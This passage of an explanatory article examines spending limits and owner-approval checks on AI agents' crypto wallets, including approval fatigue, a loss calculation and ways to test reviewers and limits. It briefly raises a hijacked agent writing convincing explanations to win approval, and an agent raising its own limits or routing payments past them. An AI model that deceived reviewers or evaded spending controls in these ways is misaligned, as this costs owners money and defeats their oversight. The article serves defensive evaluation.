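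One of Cobo's sample rules allows payments of up to $100 to a listed recipient, requires the owner's approval for those between $100 and $110, and blocks anything larger. It also limits the total to $500 in 24 hours. An agent could send five payments of $100 without approval, so the $500 limit does more to control losses than the approval threshold does. The owner would rarely see a request because the approval range is only $10 wide, and a real business would probably want a wider one.

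### Approving by habit

CryptoSlate warns that people who get used to approving routine prompts may also approve one that needs scrutiny, but it gives no measurements. The manuals explain how requests reach the owner but don't report how often owners refuse them. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret, since nearly every request may be legitimate. The share of bad requests that owners refuse would be more useful.

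Suppose that in one year the DAO's agent makes one fraudulent request for $20,000 and ten for $1,000 each. If the wallet requires approval only for payments over $5,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of the fraudulent requests they see, the DAO loses an average of $2,000 on the large request and all $10,000 on the smaller ones, or $12,000 in total. If the wallet requires approval for every payment over $100, the reviewer sees all $30,000 of the fraud but has ten times as many requests to review. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls to 50%, the average loss rises to $15,000. The lower threshold reduces the loss only if the reviewer still catches more than 60% of the fraud.

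If a wallet doesn't require approval for payments under $5,000, its owner gets no early sign that an agent has started making these payments to the wrong people. A daily summary could show new recipients and unusual totals without interrupting each payment, but it can prevent only later losses because the listed payments have already gone through.

The DAO can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a fake request, such as a bill from a supplier that doesn't exist, with payment disabled. If they approve several of these, the DAO should reduce the number of requests or make them easier to check before it adds another signer. A useful request would show the recipient, the amount, whether the DAO has paid that recipient before, and which rule triggered the request. This information should come from the wallet's records rather than the agent, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing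 explanation.

When a payment would exceed the 24-hour limit, MetaMask prompts the owner to set the limit again. An owner in a hurry may choose a high limit to avoid another prompt, and that limit stays in force after the payment. Approving only that payment would avoid this.

### What the companies' evidence can support

Coinbase called x402 "battle-tested" after more than 50 million transactions. The volume is good evidence that the protocol can handle many payments, but it doesn't show how many were fraudulent or how well a wallet's limits resist an attacker. Cobo's guide cites a forecast by unnamed analysts that agents will manage more than $50 billion by 2027. That forecast concerns demand for the wallets and doesn't show whether they are safe.

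According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, MetaMask covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its checks marked as safe. Having to pay for some of its own mistakes gives the company a reason to keep the checks accurate. However, an owner with a $50,000 daily limit could lose far more than the cover pays, and the cover depends on conditions in a separate agreement.

There are few independent tests, and they examine types of control more than particular products. The tests of caps and allowlists by Wang and colleagues and by Ghosh don't give a failure rate for Fireblocks, Circle, Coinbase, MetaMask or Cobo.

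An owner can still test a wallet before trusting it with much money. They could put in $20, set a daily limit of $5, and try to exceed the limit with an ordinary transfer, a swap, a token approval and an x402 payment, sending everything to accounts they control. They could also try to raise the limit using only the access the agent has. These tests would show which payments the limit doesn't count and whether the agent can change its own rules, but not how the wallet would cope with a skilled attacker.
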